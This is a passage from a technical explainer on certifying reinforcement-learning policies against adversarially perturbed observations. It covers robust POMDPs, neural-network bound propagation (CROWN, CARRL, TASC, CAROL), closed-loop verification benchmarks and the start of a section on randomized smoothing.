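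This works because the adversary of a fixed policy faces an ordinary MDP. Its actions are the false observations, its reward is the agent's loss, and it sees the true state. In such an MDP some optimal policy is deterministic and ignores the past, so the worst adversary needs neither randomness nor memory. Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary without memory, but memory would not let it do more harm to a policy that has none itself.

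We can also read the equation as a robust MDP. Each ŝ leads to one distribution over actions, and therefore one over next states. The adversary picks among these next-state distributions separately in each state. Unlike in a standard robust MDP, the uncertainty set depends on the policy. A policy that reacts less to its observations gives the adversary fewer options, which is why Zhang and colleagues penalize strong reactions during training.

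### Why there may be no best policy

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, arranged in a circle. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next. It receives a reward of 1 for moving out of S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states, regardless of the true state.

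| Policy | Worst case from S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

Without an adversary, the policy in the top row is optimal and earns 100 from every state. The adversary defeats it by showing S₂ when the true state is S₁, which makes the agent stay, and S₁ when the true state is S₂ or S₃, which makes it move on. An agent that chooses its action by tossing a coin ignores its observations, so the adversary has no influence and the agent earns a reward half the time.

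No deterministic policy does as well as the coin-flip policy in every state. Six of the eight deterministic policies stay after some observations and move after others, so the adversary can dictate their actions and hold their reward at zero. Of the other two, one always stays and earns nothing from S₁, and the other always moves and earns about 33. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every randomized policy in every state.

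Also, no stationary policy is best in every state. Always staying earns the maximum of 100 from S₂ and S₃. To match this, a policy has to stay with certainty after every observation, because the adversary can show any of the three states. But then it earns nothing from S₁, where the coin earns 50. The last two rows, which follow from the same equation, show the trade-off. Staying with probability 0.9 earns more than the coin from every state, but raising the probability to 0.99 increases the return from S₂ and S₃ and lowers it from S₁.

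Certificates still work despite this, because any given policy has a definite worst-case value from each state. But it does mean we have to choose a starting state, or a weighting of starting states, before looking for the best policy.

The result also covers only policies without memory. If the agent knows it starts in S₁, it can ignore its observations, move once, and then stay forever. This earns 1 at every step, for the full 100, whatever the adversary does. The agent only has to remember whether it has already moved.

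### Beliefs and finite-state controllers

Memory is central to POMDPs, in which sensor errors have known probabilities. After action a leads to state s′, the agent receives observation o with probability Z(o | a, s′). It can summarize everything it has seen and done in a belief b, which gives the probability of each state. After each step it updates the belief by

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | a, s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

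where the sum runs over the previous states s and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the cart is standing still and assigns a probability of 0.1 to being near the stairs. Its camera reports an edge 90 percent of the time near the stairs and 20 percent of the time elsewhere. After one report of an edge, the probability rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one third. A second report raises it to about 0.69.

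A POMDP is equivalent to a fully observed MDP whose states are beliefs, but there are infinitely many beliefs. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, note that finding a policy that meets a given requirement is undecidable even when the probabilities are known exactly, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

Many methods are therefore limited to finite-state controllers. Such a controller has a fixed number of memory nodes, an action for each node, and a rule that picks the next node based on the current node and the observation. The cart might have a node for cruising and one for creeping, and switch to creeping when the camera reports an edge. If it should cruise again only after two clear reports in a row, it needs a third node to record the first one.

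In a robust POMDP, the transition or observation probabilities are known only to lie in a given set. The agent can no longer compute its belief, because the update requires the probabilities that an adversary picked from that set, which the agent doesn't see.

### When the adversary must commit

Fixed and changing adversaries are equivalent for stationary policies in rectangular robust MDPs, but this equivalence fails in robust POMDPs because agents there generally need memory. Bovy and colleagues use the term stickiness for how soon the adversary must commit. The effect of the delivery drone's dented blade is fixed from the start, the wind can always change, and other cases fall in between. For example, a city may try several positions for the monitors in its no-fly zones before settling on one, which fixes the drone's chance of detection from then on.

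In a small rectangular model, Bovy and colleagues find an optimal value of 66⅔ against an adversary that commits to its choices at the start and 65½ against one that never commits. The second adversary can use what happened earlier, which matters because the agent's next action also depends on it.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rover with a fixed controller. The rover can cross sand that is large and smooth or small and angular, but gets stuck in sand that is large and angular or small and smooth. It measures size first and texture second. Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should avoid it, and the adversary can set the error rate of each measurement anywhere between 0.01 and 0.11.

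If the rover correctly reads "large", it enters the sand only if it then misreads the texture as smooth, so the adversary wants a high error rate for texture. If it misreads the size as "small", it enters when it correctly reads "angular", so the adversary wants a low one. An adversary that has to commit to one error rate for texture gets the rover stuck with probability

0.89 × 0.11 + 0.11 × 0.89 = 0.196.

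An adversary that can adapt the error rate to the first reading achieves

0.89 × 0.11 + 0.11 × 0.99 = 0.207.

Over all four kinds of sand, this lowers the controller's worst-case value from 0.8521 to 0.8466.

The order of moves within a step can also change the value. In another example by Bovy and colleagues, the agent chooses between actions a and b, and the adversary sets one number p that affects both. If the adversary sees the action first, it sets p to 0.1 against a and to 0.9 against b, and the agent gets 30 either way. If the adversary has to set p first, its best choice is 0.5, and the agent tosses a coin and gets 150. This model is fully observed but not rectangular, because p links the two actions. In a rectangular model, seeing the action first would not help the adversary.

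The safest adversary to assume for certification is one that sees each action and never commits to a fixed model, because a certificate against it also holds against weaker adversaries. Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier methods and found that four assume an adversary that never commits and moves second, while two assume one that commits at the start and moves first. One of the six defines its problem with a single fixed model but solves it for a changing one. In a worst-case analysis, this mismatch makes the bound pessimistic but still valid.

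Bovy and colleagues also translate the robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game, in which two players with limited views take turns. They prove that this game has an equilibrium when the number of steps is finite, meaning a pair of policies such that neither player gains by changing only its own. So the minimax value exists, and some policy of the agent attains it. They leave open whether this holds for discounted rewards over an unlimited number of steps.

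This does not contradict the result for SA-MDPs, because that result was about a single policy without memory that is best from every state, whereas here the starting state is given and the policy may use memory.

### How hard it is to find a safe policy

Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, showed that the translation also works in the other direction. ω-regular objectives are logical requirements on a whole run, such as never entering a bad state or eventually reaching a target. The result requires rectangular uncertainty sets with flat sides, so that a finite list of corners describes each set. L1 balls and probability intervals qualify, but KL balls do not because they are curved.

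The translation from a robust POMDP to a game adds a position for every state-action pair. There the adversary picks a corner of the uncertainty set, and by randomizing over the corners it can produce any distribution in the set. The reverse translation replaces each of the adversary's positions with a state in which the agent has only one action. The uncertainty set of that state contains all mixtures of the distributions that the adversary's moves would have produced. The extra state also lets the adversary observe something new between the agent's action and its own move, as it may in the game.

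Both translations increase the model's size only linearly, so complexity results for games carry over to robust POMDPs. The results for safety, meaning that the agent never enters a bad state, are as follows.

| Question | Agent sees the state | Agent sees only observations |
|---|---|---|
| Can some policy rule out failure in every possible run? | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can some policy stay safe with at least a given probability? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable |

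An EXPTIME-complete question can be answered in time that grows exponentially with the size of the model, and it is as hard as any other question that can be. No algorithm can therefore answer it in polynomial time for all models. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. If a question is in both, that is good evidence that it is not among the hardest in NP.

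Demanding certain safety is easier than demanding safety with a probability of, say, 0.99. To rule out failure completely, the agent only has to track the set of possible states, not how likely each one is. The number of such sets is finite, about a million for 20 hidden states. For a threshold of 0.99, the exact probabilities matter, and the agent can have infinitely many different beliefs. Requiring safety with probability 1 is no harder than ruling out failure, because any possible failure occurs after finitely many steps and so has positive probability.

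The undecidability result applies to problems with an unlimited time horizon and policies with unlimited memory. It doesn't rule out solving particular models or proving that a particular controller is safe with probability 0.99.

### Searching for a robust controller

The search is easier if we fix the number of memory nodes in advance. Cubuktepe and colleagues pair every hidden state with every memory node and treat the pairs as the states of a larger model. A controller with memory for the original model is then a policy without memory for the larger one. Finding the best such policy is still NP-hard, because it must act the same way in all states that look the same. Their method searches for a good policy in four steps.

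1. Write the search as an optimization problem. The unknowns are the action probabilities and the value of each state, and the values must be achievable for every distribution in the given probability intervals. This gives infinitely many constraints.
2. Replace the infinitely many constraints with finitely many. Finding the worst distribution at one state is a linear program, and every feasible solution of its dual problem gives a valid lower bound, as every λ did for the KL ball.
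3. The remaining difficulty is that action probabilities multiply values, which makes the problem nonconvex. Approximate these products by linear functions near the previous solution, and limit how far the next solution may move.
4. Solve the resulting linear program, check exactly whether the new policy meets the requirement against every allowed distribution, and repeat from step 3 if necessary.

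The linear approximation can be wrong, but the check in step 4 does not depend on it, so errors in the search cannot produce a false certificate. These errors can still make the method miss a better controller, since it finds only local optima. Cubuktepe and colleagues report that the method solves models with hundreds of thousands of states, and they apply it to aircraft collision avoidance and spacecraft motion. An earlier method produced exponentially larger optimization problems and handled only policies without memory.

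The method assumes that the uncertainty never adds or removes a transition, so each transition's probability interval must either lie entirely above zero or contain only zero. As with KL balls, the certificate therefore doesn't cover any outcome that has zero probability in the model.

Galesloot and colleagues used a different approach in 2025, called pessimistic iterative planning. According to Kraske and colleagues, it repeatedly selects a pessimistic model from the uncertainty set and finds a finite-state controller for that model.

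### How much sensor error a controller tolerates

These methods need the uncertainty set as an input, but engineers often don't know how inaccurate a camera will be after a year of use. Kraske and colleagues instead start with a finished controller and a loss of value Δ that its designer would accept. Their algorithm, Robust Interval Search, looks for the largest error δ in the observation probabilities that never causes a greater loss. Every probability Z(o | a, s′) may change by up to δ, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1.

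1. Compute the controller's value with the nominal sensor model and subtract Δ. The result is the floor.
2. Compute the worst-case value for δ = 1. If it is at or above the floor, return 1.
3. Otherwise, try the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1. If the worst-case value there is at or above the floor, continue with the upper half of the interval, and if not, with the lower half.
4. Keep halving until the interval is short enough, and return its lower end.

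Halving works because a larger δ only adds sensor models to the set, so the worst-case value can't rise. The search returns the lower end, which is sound because that δ has passed the check. It takes 24 halvings to reach the tolerance of 10⁻⁷ that Kraske and colleagues use.

Most of the work is computing the worst case for a given δ, and the method depends on whether the adversary has to commit. If it does not, the sensor errors may depend on the whole history, and there can be infinitely many histories. But the controller's future behavior depends on the history only through its current node. Kraske and colleagues prove that it is therefore enough to let the errors depend on the node, which leaves finitely many state-node pairs.

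They then split each time step in two. First the state changes, with known probabilities, and then the observation moves the controller to its next node, with probabilities that lie in intervals. If they combined the two transitions, the worst case might use observation probabilities that don't add up to 1. At each pair, the algorithm gives as much probability as the intervals allow to the next nodes with the lowest values, much like the procedure for the L1 ball. The running time is polynomial in the size of this model.

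If the adversary has to commit, the same unknown error rate appears in several places, as it did for the rover's two texture measurements. The problem is then NP-hard, and the known upper bound on the running time is exponential in the number of unknown rates. The algorithm first treats each appearance of a rate as independent, which gives a valid but pessimistic bound. It then divides the range of possible rates into smaller and smaller boxes until the bound is tight enough.

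Kraske and colleagues tested both versions on standard problems. In RockSample, a rover examines rocks with a noisy sensor and decides which to collect. In Tiger, the agent listens at two doors to find out which one has a tiger behind it.

| Problem | Hidden states | Time if errors may change | Time if errors are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid | 801 | 1.7 s | 121 s |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid | 6,273 | 351 s | 12,487 s |
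| RockSample, 8 × 8 grid | 16,385 | 1,844 s | not reported |
| Tiger, 5 steps | 12 | 0.006 s | 277 s |
| Tiger, 6 steps | 14 | 0.013 s | out of memory |

The difference between the columns is large, although they are not exactly comparable because the fixed-error version looked only 35 steps ahead and its times leave out part of the program. On the 8 × 8 grid, the changing-error version handled a model with 1.5 million combined states in about half an hour. The fixed-error version ran out of memory on a Tiger problem with 14 states, because 10 unknown rates mattered there, compared with two in RockSample.

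The tolerances vary widely by problem. In Tiger, the controller loses 5 percent of its value at δ = 0.003 and 85 percent at δ = 0.047. On the 5 × 5 RockSample grid, it loses 5 percent at δ = 0.14 and only 35 percent even at δ = 1. At δ = 1, the adversary in this test could choose any reading possible under the nominal model, so it had nearly as much freedom as the adversary in an SA-MDP.

The paper's most useful application may be its comparison of two factory inspection policies, one for a machine with 99 percent accuracy and one for a machine with about 90 percent. Each policy passes about 1 in 100 faulty parts on its own machine, so nominal performance is no reason to prefer either. But the policy for the less accurate machine tolerates much more measurement error before too many faulty parts pass.

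The guarantee for δ assumes an exact worst-case computation, but the programs approximate it to within 10⁻⁷, which could matter only in borderline cases. More seriously, the adversary can't introduce readings with a nominal probability of zero. If the designer never considered that the camera might return a black image, the certificate doesn't cover that failure. The transition probabilities also have to be exact, and the designer can't tell from a single δ for all readings which sensor to improve.

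### Why checking is easier than searching

Someone analyzing a model of the environment can see the true state even though the agent cannot. Once the controller is fixed, the state and the controller's memory node together determine what can happen next, apart from the adversary's choice. The analyst can therefore list all state-node pairs and compute the worst case from each, without tracking beliefs, because the controller doesn't use them.

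A search for the best controller has to account for beliefs, at least implicitly. Many hidden states lead to the same observations, so a change that helps in one of them may hurt in another, as in the circle of three states. More memory might also help, and there is no general limit on how much memory could be useful. A search through larger and larger controllers may eventually find one that passes the check, but if every controller so far has failed, a larger one may still pass.

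Checking can be difficult, as it is for the version of Robust Interval Search with fixed errors. The problem is the same as with the cart's tires in the previous section, and the remedy is again to let the adversary choose separately each time. For a simplified rover and an acceptable loss of 10 percent, this change lowered the certified δ only from 0.108 to 0.101.

All of this requires a finite list of states, memory nodes and observations. We cannot make such a list for a neural network that steers the cart from camera images, because even a small budget allows far too many altered images to try one by one. To take the minimum in the SA-MDP equation for such a policy, we need a bound on the network's output that holds for all of these images at once.

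## Certificates from bounds on the neural network

The simplest way to bound a network's output over a set of inputs is interval bound propagation, which runs the network on intervals instead of numbers. It is fast, and its bounds contain every possible output. They also contain impossible ones, and this excess tends to grow with every layer and time step.

### Pushing an interval through a network

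A typical network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights W and add a vector b, and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero. If the inputs to a linear layer lie within a radius r of a center c, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| is W without its minus signs. To bound the output of a ReLU, we apply the function to both ends of its input interval.

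For example, let a network with two ReLUs estimate the value of accelerating the cart from two sensor readings:

Q = 5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Both readings are 0, and each may be off by up to 1. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and these bounds put Q between 1 and 5. The true minimum of Q is 3. A value of 1 would require both ReLUs to output 2 at once, but the first does so only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1.

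The same thing happens with x − x, which is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. The rectangular bound for the cart's tires was too low for the same reason.

### Linear bounds and splitting

The CROWN family of methods avoids part of this loss by keeping the inputs as symbols, so that they can cancel. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how its best-known tool works. ReLUs are the obstacle because they are not linear. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, there are three cases:

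- If u ≤ 0, the output is 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is z.
- Otherwise, the output lies between the lines αz and u(z − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2, so each ReLU is at most z/2 + 1. Substituting this gives

Q ≥ 5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = 3 − x₁.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the lower bound is 2, which is better than 1 but still below 3.

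In a deeper network, the program works backward from the output. To get a lower bound, it replaces each ReLU with its lower line where the ReLU's coefficient is positive and with its upper line where the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the formula for the preceding linear layer and repeats both steps until only the inputs remain. One pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The limits l and u for each hidden unit come from running the same procedure on the earlier part of the network.

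If the bound is still too loose, the program can split the input box, bound each part and take the lowest result. Splitting the example at x₁ = 0 raises the bound from 2 to 2.33, and splitting the worse half again raises it to 2.6. The tool, α,β-CROWN, first searches for a counterexample, then tries a single bound, and splits only if both fail. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out, it returns "unknown".

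Splitting suits controllers with a few inputs. Halving the range of every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image would produce 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

Many agents use a Q-network, which estimates each action's Q-value, the total reward the agent will receive if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterward. Such an agent ordinarily takes the action with the highest estimate. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) proposes CARRL, which instead computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all possible true states within ε of the observed one and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

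The linear relaxation makes this quick. It gives a bound of the form Q ≥ A·s + Γ, whose minimum over the allowed states is

A·s_obs + Γ − Σ εᵢ|Aᵢ|,

if sensor i may be off by at most εᵢ. In the example, A = (−1, 0) and Γ = 3, so the result is 0 + 3 − 1 = 2. Each sensor has its own εᵢ, which is useful when one reports meters and another radians.

A loose bound can change the decision. If braking is worth 2.5 in every state, accelerating is the better robust choice because its true worst case is 3, but CARRL brakes because its lower bound for accelerating is only 2. This seems to have been rare in the one test of it, a pedestrian-avoidance simulation in which Everett and colleagues also computed tighter bounds using a slower method. For ε below 0.1, the looser and tighter bounds led to the same action more than 99 percent of the time.

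CARRL also returns a certificate for each decision, which is the highest upper bound on any action's value minus the lower bound on the chosen action's value. In the example, no action is worth more than 5 and braking is worth at least 2.5, so braking is at most 2.5 points worse than the best action for the true state.

These points are the network's estimates, but Everett and colleagues assume that training has produced the exact optimal Q-function. If the network overestimates the value of a shortcut past the stairs, the certificate correctly bounds that estimate but may not hold for the points the agent actually earns. Even an exact Q-function would not give a guarantee for the whole episode, because its values are for an agent that acts optimally from the next step on, and the adversary will still be corrupting the agent's observations then.

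CARRL defended well against attacks in simulation when ε was about right. In a task where the agent balances a pole for up to 200 steps, an attack of size 0.075 cut the ordinary agent's reward from 200 to 105, and CARRL with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. CARRL also reduced collisions with pedestrians in a navigation task, but the reward dropped once ε exceeded about 0.2. With ε = 2, the agent ran away from the other pedestrian and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent entering states far from its training data, where the assumption of a correct Q-function fails. CARRL added little computation time, taking 1.85 milliseconds per decision instead of 0.30.

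For sensors with Gaussian noise, they suggest setting ε to two standard deviations for 95 percent confidence. That confidence level applies to one reading. Over 100 independent readings, the chance that every error stays within ε is below 1 percent.

### Following every action the adversary can cause

Certifying safety over several steps requires knowing where each action leads. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik certify multi-step safety with a search algorithm called TASC, for policies made of two networks. One network, g, predicts the true state, such as the positions of nearby cars, from a camera image. The other, a Q-network, chooses an action based on the predicted state. They call this design partially supervised reinforcement learning because g learns from images labeled with the true state, which is available during training but not afterward.

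TASC models the environment as a deterministic POMDP, in which the state and action fully determine the next state, and the state fully determines the image. It searches a preset list for the largest ε at which no attack can lead to an unsafe state within T steps.

1. Simulate the run without an attack from a known starting state. If it is unsafe, return ε = 0.
2. Take the next ε on the list. At each state along the run, bound the output of g over all images within ε of the true one. This gives a box containing every state that g could predict.
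3. Bound the Q-value of each action over that box. Rule out an action if its upper bound is below another action's lower bound, and assume that the adversary can induce any of the others.
4. Simulate each remaining action from the true state, and repeat steps 2 and 3 at the state it leads to, until all branches are T steps long.
5. If any branch reaches an unsafe state, return the previous ε. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

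If the Q-value is between 2.5 and 4 for steering, between 2 and 3 for braking, and between 1 and 2.2 for accelerating, the adversary cannot make the car accelerate. It may be able to make the car brake, so TASC follows both steering and braking. A larger ε can only add actions, so the algorithm keeps the existing tree and explores only the new branches.

Each branch contains one exact true state rather than a box of states, so errors in the network bounds add branches but don't widen from one step to the next. The result is sound as long as the list of actions includes every action the adversary can induce. If the list includes only those actions, the returned ε is also within one grid step of the true limit. Relaxed bounds can add impossible actions to the list, so the true limit may be much higher than the returned ε.

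Wu and colleagues need only a simulator that produces the next state and its image for any state and action, not the equations of motion. The certificate is valid for one starting state and T steps. If the environment were random, the tree would also need a branch for every possible outcome.

The number of branches can grow exponentially with T. With five actions, there are almost 10 million sequences of 10 steps and about 30 billion of 15. Wu and colleagues report that, in their driving simulations, TASC explored less than 5 percent of the tree at the shortest horizon, 5 steps, less than 0.01 percent at 10 steps, and less than 0.001 percent at 15. These percentages are less impressive than they look because the program stopped at 500 nodes, which would be 0.004 percent of a 10-step tree with five actions. The fact that few runs reached this limit is more informative, although some may have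 ended early because they found an unsafe state.

The simulations covered a highway, a two-way road and an exit lane, and a state was unsafe if the car collided or came within one unit of distance of another vehicle. Neither policies without adversarial training nor those with ordinary adversarial training received a meaningful certificate. Methods that use network bounds during training, such as RADIAL, did better. A hybrid that applies such bounds to both the whole policy and the error of g was the most consistent, combining high reward with certified safety in all three scenarios. The training attacks changed each pixel by at most one to three brightness levels out of 255.

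### Bounding the reward of a whole episode

TASC needs a short list of actions, which a robot with continuous motor commands doesn't have. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) addresses this case with a method called CAROL. Abstract interpretation is a program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. CAROL applies it to a loop of adversary, policy and environment. Because the true environment is unknown, CAROL uses a model of it learned from experience.

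Their example has two steps. The state starts at 1, and the adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5. The policy uses the observation as the action, the reward is the true state plus the action, and the next state is the same sum plus zero-mean random noise. The table leaves out the noise.

| | No attack | Interval bound | Adversary subtracts 0.5 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
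| First reward | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Second state | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Second action | 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Second reward | 4 | 2.5 to 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 to 8 | 4 |

The certified minimum of 4 is exact, because an adversary that always subtracts 0.5 attains it. Lowering either observation lowers everything that follows, so a single adversary can make the worst choice at every step.

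Interval bounds do much worse on a policy that corrects errors. In the same system without noise, if the action is minus the observation, the next state is the state minus itself minus the sensor error, so it always lies within 0.5 of zero. Interval arithmetic treats the state and the action as unrelated, so the radius of its bound is 0.5 after one step, 1.5 after two, 3.5 after three, and 511.5 after ten. The same overestimation as in x − x occurs at every step and makes a good controller look unstable. Keeping the state as a symbol throughout each step removes the overestimation completely in this example, but some of it remains with a nonlinear network.

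CAROL computes its bound by drawing a starting state and a sequence of random noise, and then propagating a box that contains every state the adversary could cause with that noise. After each step, it widens the box by ε_E, an allowance for errors in the learned model. It adds up the lowest possible rewards and averages the totals over N draws. Call this average R̂. The soundness theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward R under the worst adversary satisfies

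R ≥ R̂ − √( Var / (δN) ) − ( 1 − (1 − δ_E)^T ) C.

The square-root term accounts for sampling error, and Var is the variance of the totals. With 25 draws and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.89 standard deviations. The last term accounts for model errors larger than ε_E, which have probability at most δ_E per step. If δ_E is 0.1, the factor multiplying C is 0.65 for 10 steps and 0.88 for 20.

The published version of Yang and colleagues' paper gives C explicitly. C is proportional to the largest possible model error and can grow exponentially with T if the model and the policy amplify differences. If together they double a difference at each step, C contains a factor of about 1,000 for 10 steps and about a million for 20.

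Yang and colleagues report certified rewards as values of R̂, before either deduction. They could not measure the model error over all states and actions, so they estimated it from runs of random policies and chose ε_E to cover 90 percent of the errors. An adversary might push the robot into states that random policies seldom visit, where the model could be less accurate. The published numbers are therefore best read as bounds for the learned model, with an allowance for typical errors.

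The experiments used four walking and running robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. With a perturbation budget of ε = 1/255 per step, CAROL's policies had better certified rewards than the three methods it was compared with. But the bounds were no longer good at 10 steps for the four-legged Ant and at 20 for HalfCheetah, while an episode normally lasts up to 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the combined effect of worst-case attacks and loose bounds.

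They also attacked the policies in simulation, with a much larger budget of 0.05 or 0.075. The table compares CAROL with MBPO, the ordinary algorithm it builds on.

| Robot | MBPO, no attack | MBPO, attacked | CAROL, no attack | CAROL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 | 2,874 | 3,290 | 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 | 406 | 5,697 | 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 2,315 | 5,822 | 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,617 | 3,784 | 3,774 |

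The improvement on Ant is large, but no certificate supports it, because the attack was 13 times larger than the certified budget and lasted whole episodes instead of a few steps. When Yang and colleagues compared attacks and certificates from the same starting state, the gap widened with the horizon.

CAROL also uses its bounds during training, penalizing the policy if the guaranteed reward falls too far below the ordinary reward. This roughly doubles the time per training step. The penalty covers only one step ahead, which may be one reason longer certificates remain difficult.

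### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

Control engineers often know the equations of motion, so they don't have to learn a model. They then ask whether the system can reach an unsafe state from any starting state in a given box. Verification tools alternate between bounding the controller's output over the current set of states and bounding the motion until the next control decision. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early tools often produced sets of reachable states that were far too large. Newer tools preserve more of the dependence between variables. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), for example, combines CROWN bounds on the controller with Taylor models of the motion, each a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error.

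An annual competition gives a good picture of what is now possible. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. No network had more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Controller | Hidden neurons | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 100 | 50 | Four tools verified it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
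| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 128 | 30 | Two tools verified it, in 135 and 412 s |
| Robot navigation, training on sets of states | 128 | 30 | Four tools verified it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Quadrotor | 192 | 50 | Two tools verified it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 40 | No tool verified it |

The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, so the difference in time comes from training. On the quadrotor, the slower tool split the starting box into 1,024 parts. A third tool succeeded only with a box 100 times narrower in each of its six dimensions. Simulations suggest the docking controller is safe, but nobody has proved it for the full set of starting states.

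Frequent control decisions also make verification difficult. A controller that balances a pole on a cart makes about 500 decisions in 10 seconds. One tool verified it, but only after the box of starting states was shrunk to 40 percent of its width in each of four dimensions, or 2.6 percent of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues found that the set of solved problems had hardly changed since 2025, although one tool had become much faster.

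Most of these benchmarks vary only the starting state. An adversary that also corrupts every observation would enlarge the set of possible states at each step, so the horizons in the table are probably optimistic for the attacks that CAROL considers. The results also depend on the assumed timing of control updates. Three tools verified a pendulum controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds, while the fourth modeled the updates as continuous and found a violation.

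### Ways around the limits on size and horizon

Large networks may not need direct verification if a small, verified one keeps the robot on its planned path. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that direct methods can verify networks of at most hundreds of neurons, while the motion planners it studies have millions. The paper therefore lets the planner propose a path and verifies only a small controller that tracks it. The resulting guarantees cover paths of hundreds of time steps and a continuous range of starting states.

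Another option is to choose a controller that is easier to verify. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many cells and can be written exactly as Boolean circuits, so a verifier doesn't have to bound neurons over continuous regions. If verification fails, the method derives constraints from the failure and uses them to repair part of the circuit.

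To remove the time limit altogether, we can look for a set of states that the system never leaves. Li, Zhong and colleagues describe how to do this with a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. Let ψ(w) measure the size of a disturbance w, with ψ(w) at most ν. The verifier has to prove that for every state with V(x) ≤ ρ and every allowed disturbance, the next state lies inside the box under analysis and satisfies

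V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where κ is between 0 and 1. If ν ≤ κρ, the energy can never exceed ρ. With κ = 0.1, ρ = 10 and ν = 1, for example, a state with energy 10 has energy of at most 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10 at the next step. If no state with energy up to 10 is unsafe, the system stays safe forever.

This proof checks one step over a whole region instead of following a growing set through time, so errors in the bounds do not accumulate. The disturbance can also be an error in the state the controller receives. Finding a suitable V is the hard part, and engineers often train a second network as V together with the controller. If the check fails, the controller may still be safe, and a different V might prove it. The method also needs equations of motion and a state with few enough dimensions for splitting, which excludes most policies that act directly on camera images.

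## Certificates from adding random noise to observations

The methods in the previous section need the network's weights, and their bounds get looser with every layer and time step. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by treating the policy as a black box. It adds random noise to each observation before the policy receives it, and measures how often the noisy policy succeeds. If the adversary's changes are small compared with the noise, they can't alter the success rate much, however large the network is.

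### Why noise hides small changes

Suppose the cart measures its distance to the stairs, and its software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.2 m to each reading. An adversary can shift the reading by up to 0.1 m before the software adds the noise. The distributions of noisy readings with and without the attack still mostly overlap, so any rule that acts on these readings will produce nearly the same mix of actions in both cases.

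The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, makes this exact. Let p be the probability that the cart brakes in time without an attack. Many different sets of noisy readings have probability p, and the lemma identifies the one that loses the most probability when the attack shifts the distribution. For two Gaussians of equal width, that set is everything on one side of a cutoff. If the adversary shifts the reading by B, the cart therefore still brakes in time with probability at least

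Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used this argument in 2019 to certify image classifiers.

The bound also holds for a whole sequence of readings if the adversary chooses all its shifts in advance. We can write the noise from 200 time steps as one long vector, and the attack moves the center of the noise distribution by a fixed vector of length B.

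### An adversary that reacts to the noise

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that this proof fails if the adversary chooses its shifts during the episode. The adversary can then use what the agent's actions reveal about the noise the agent has received.

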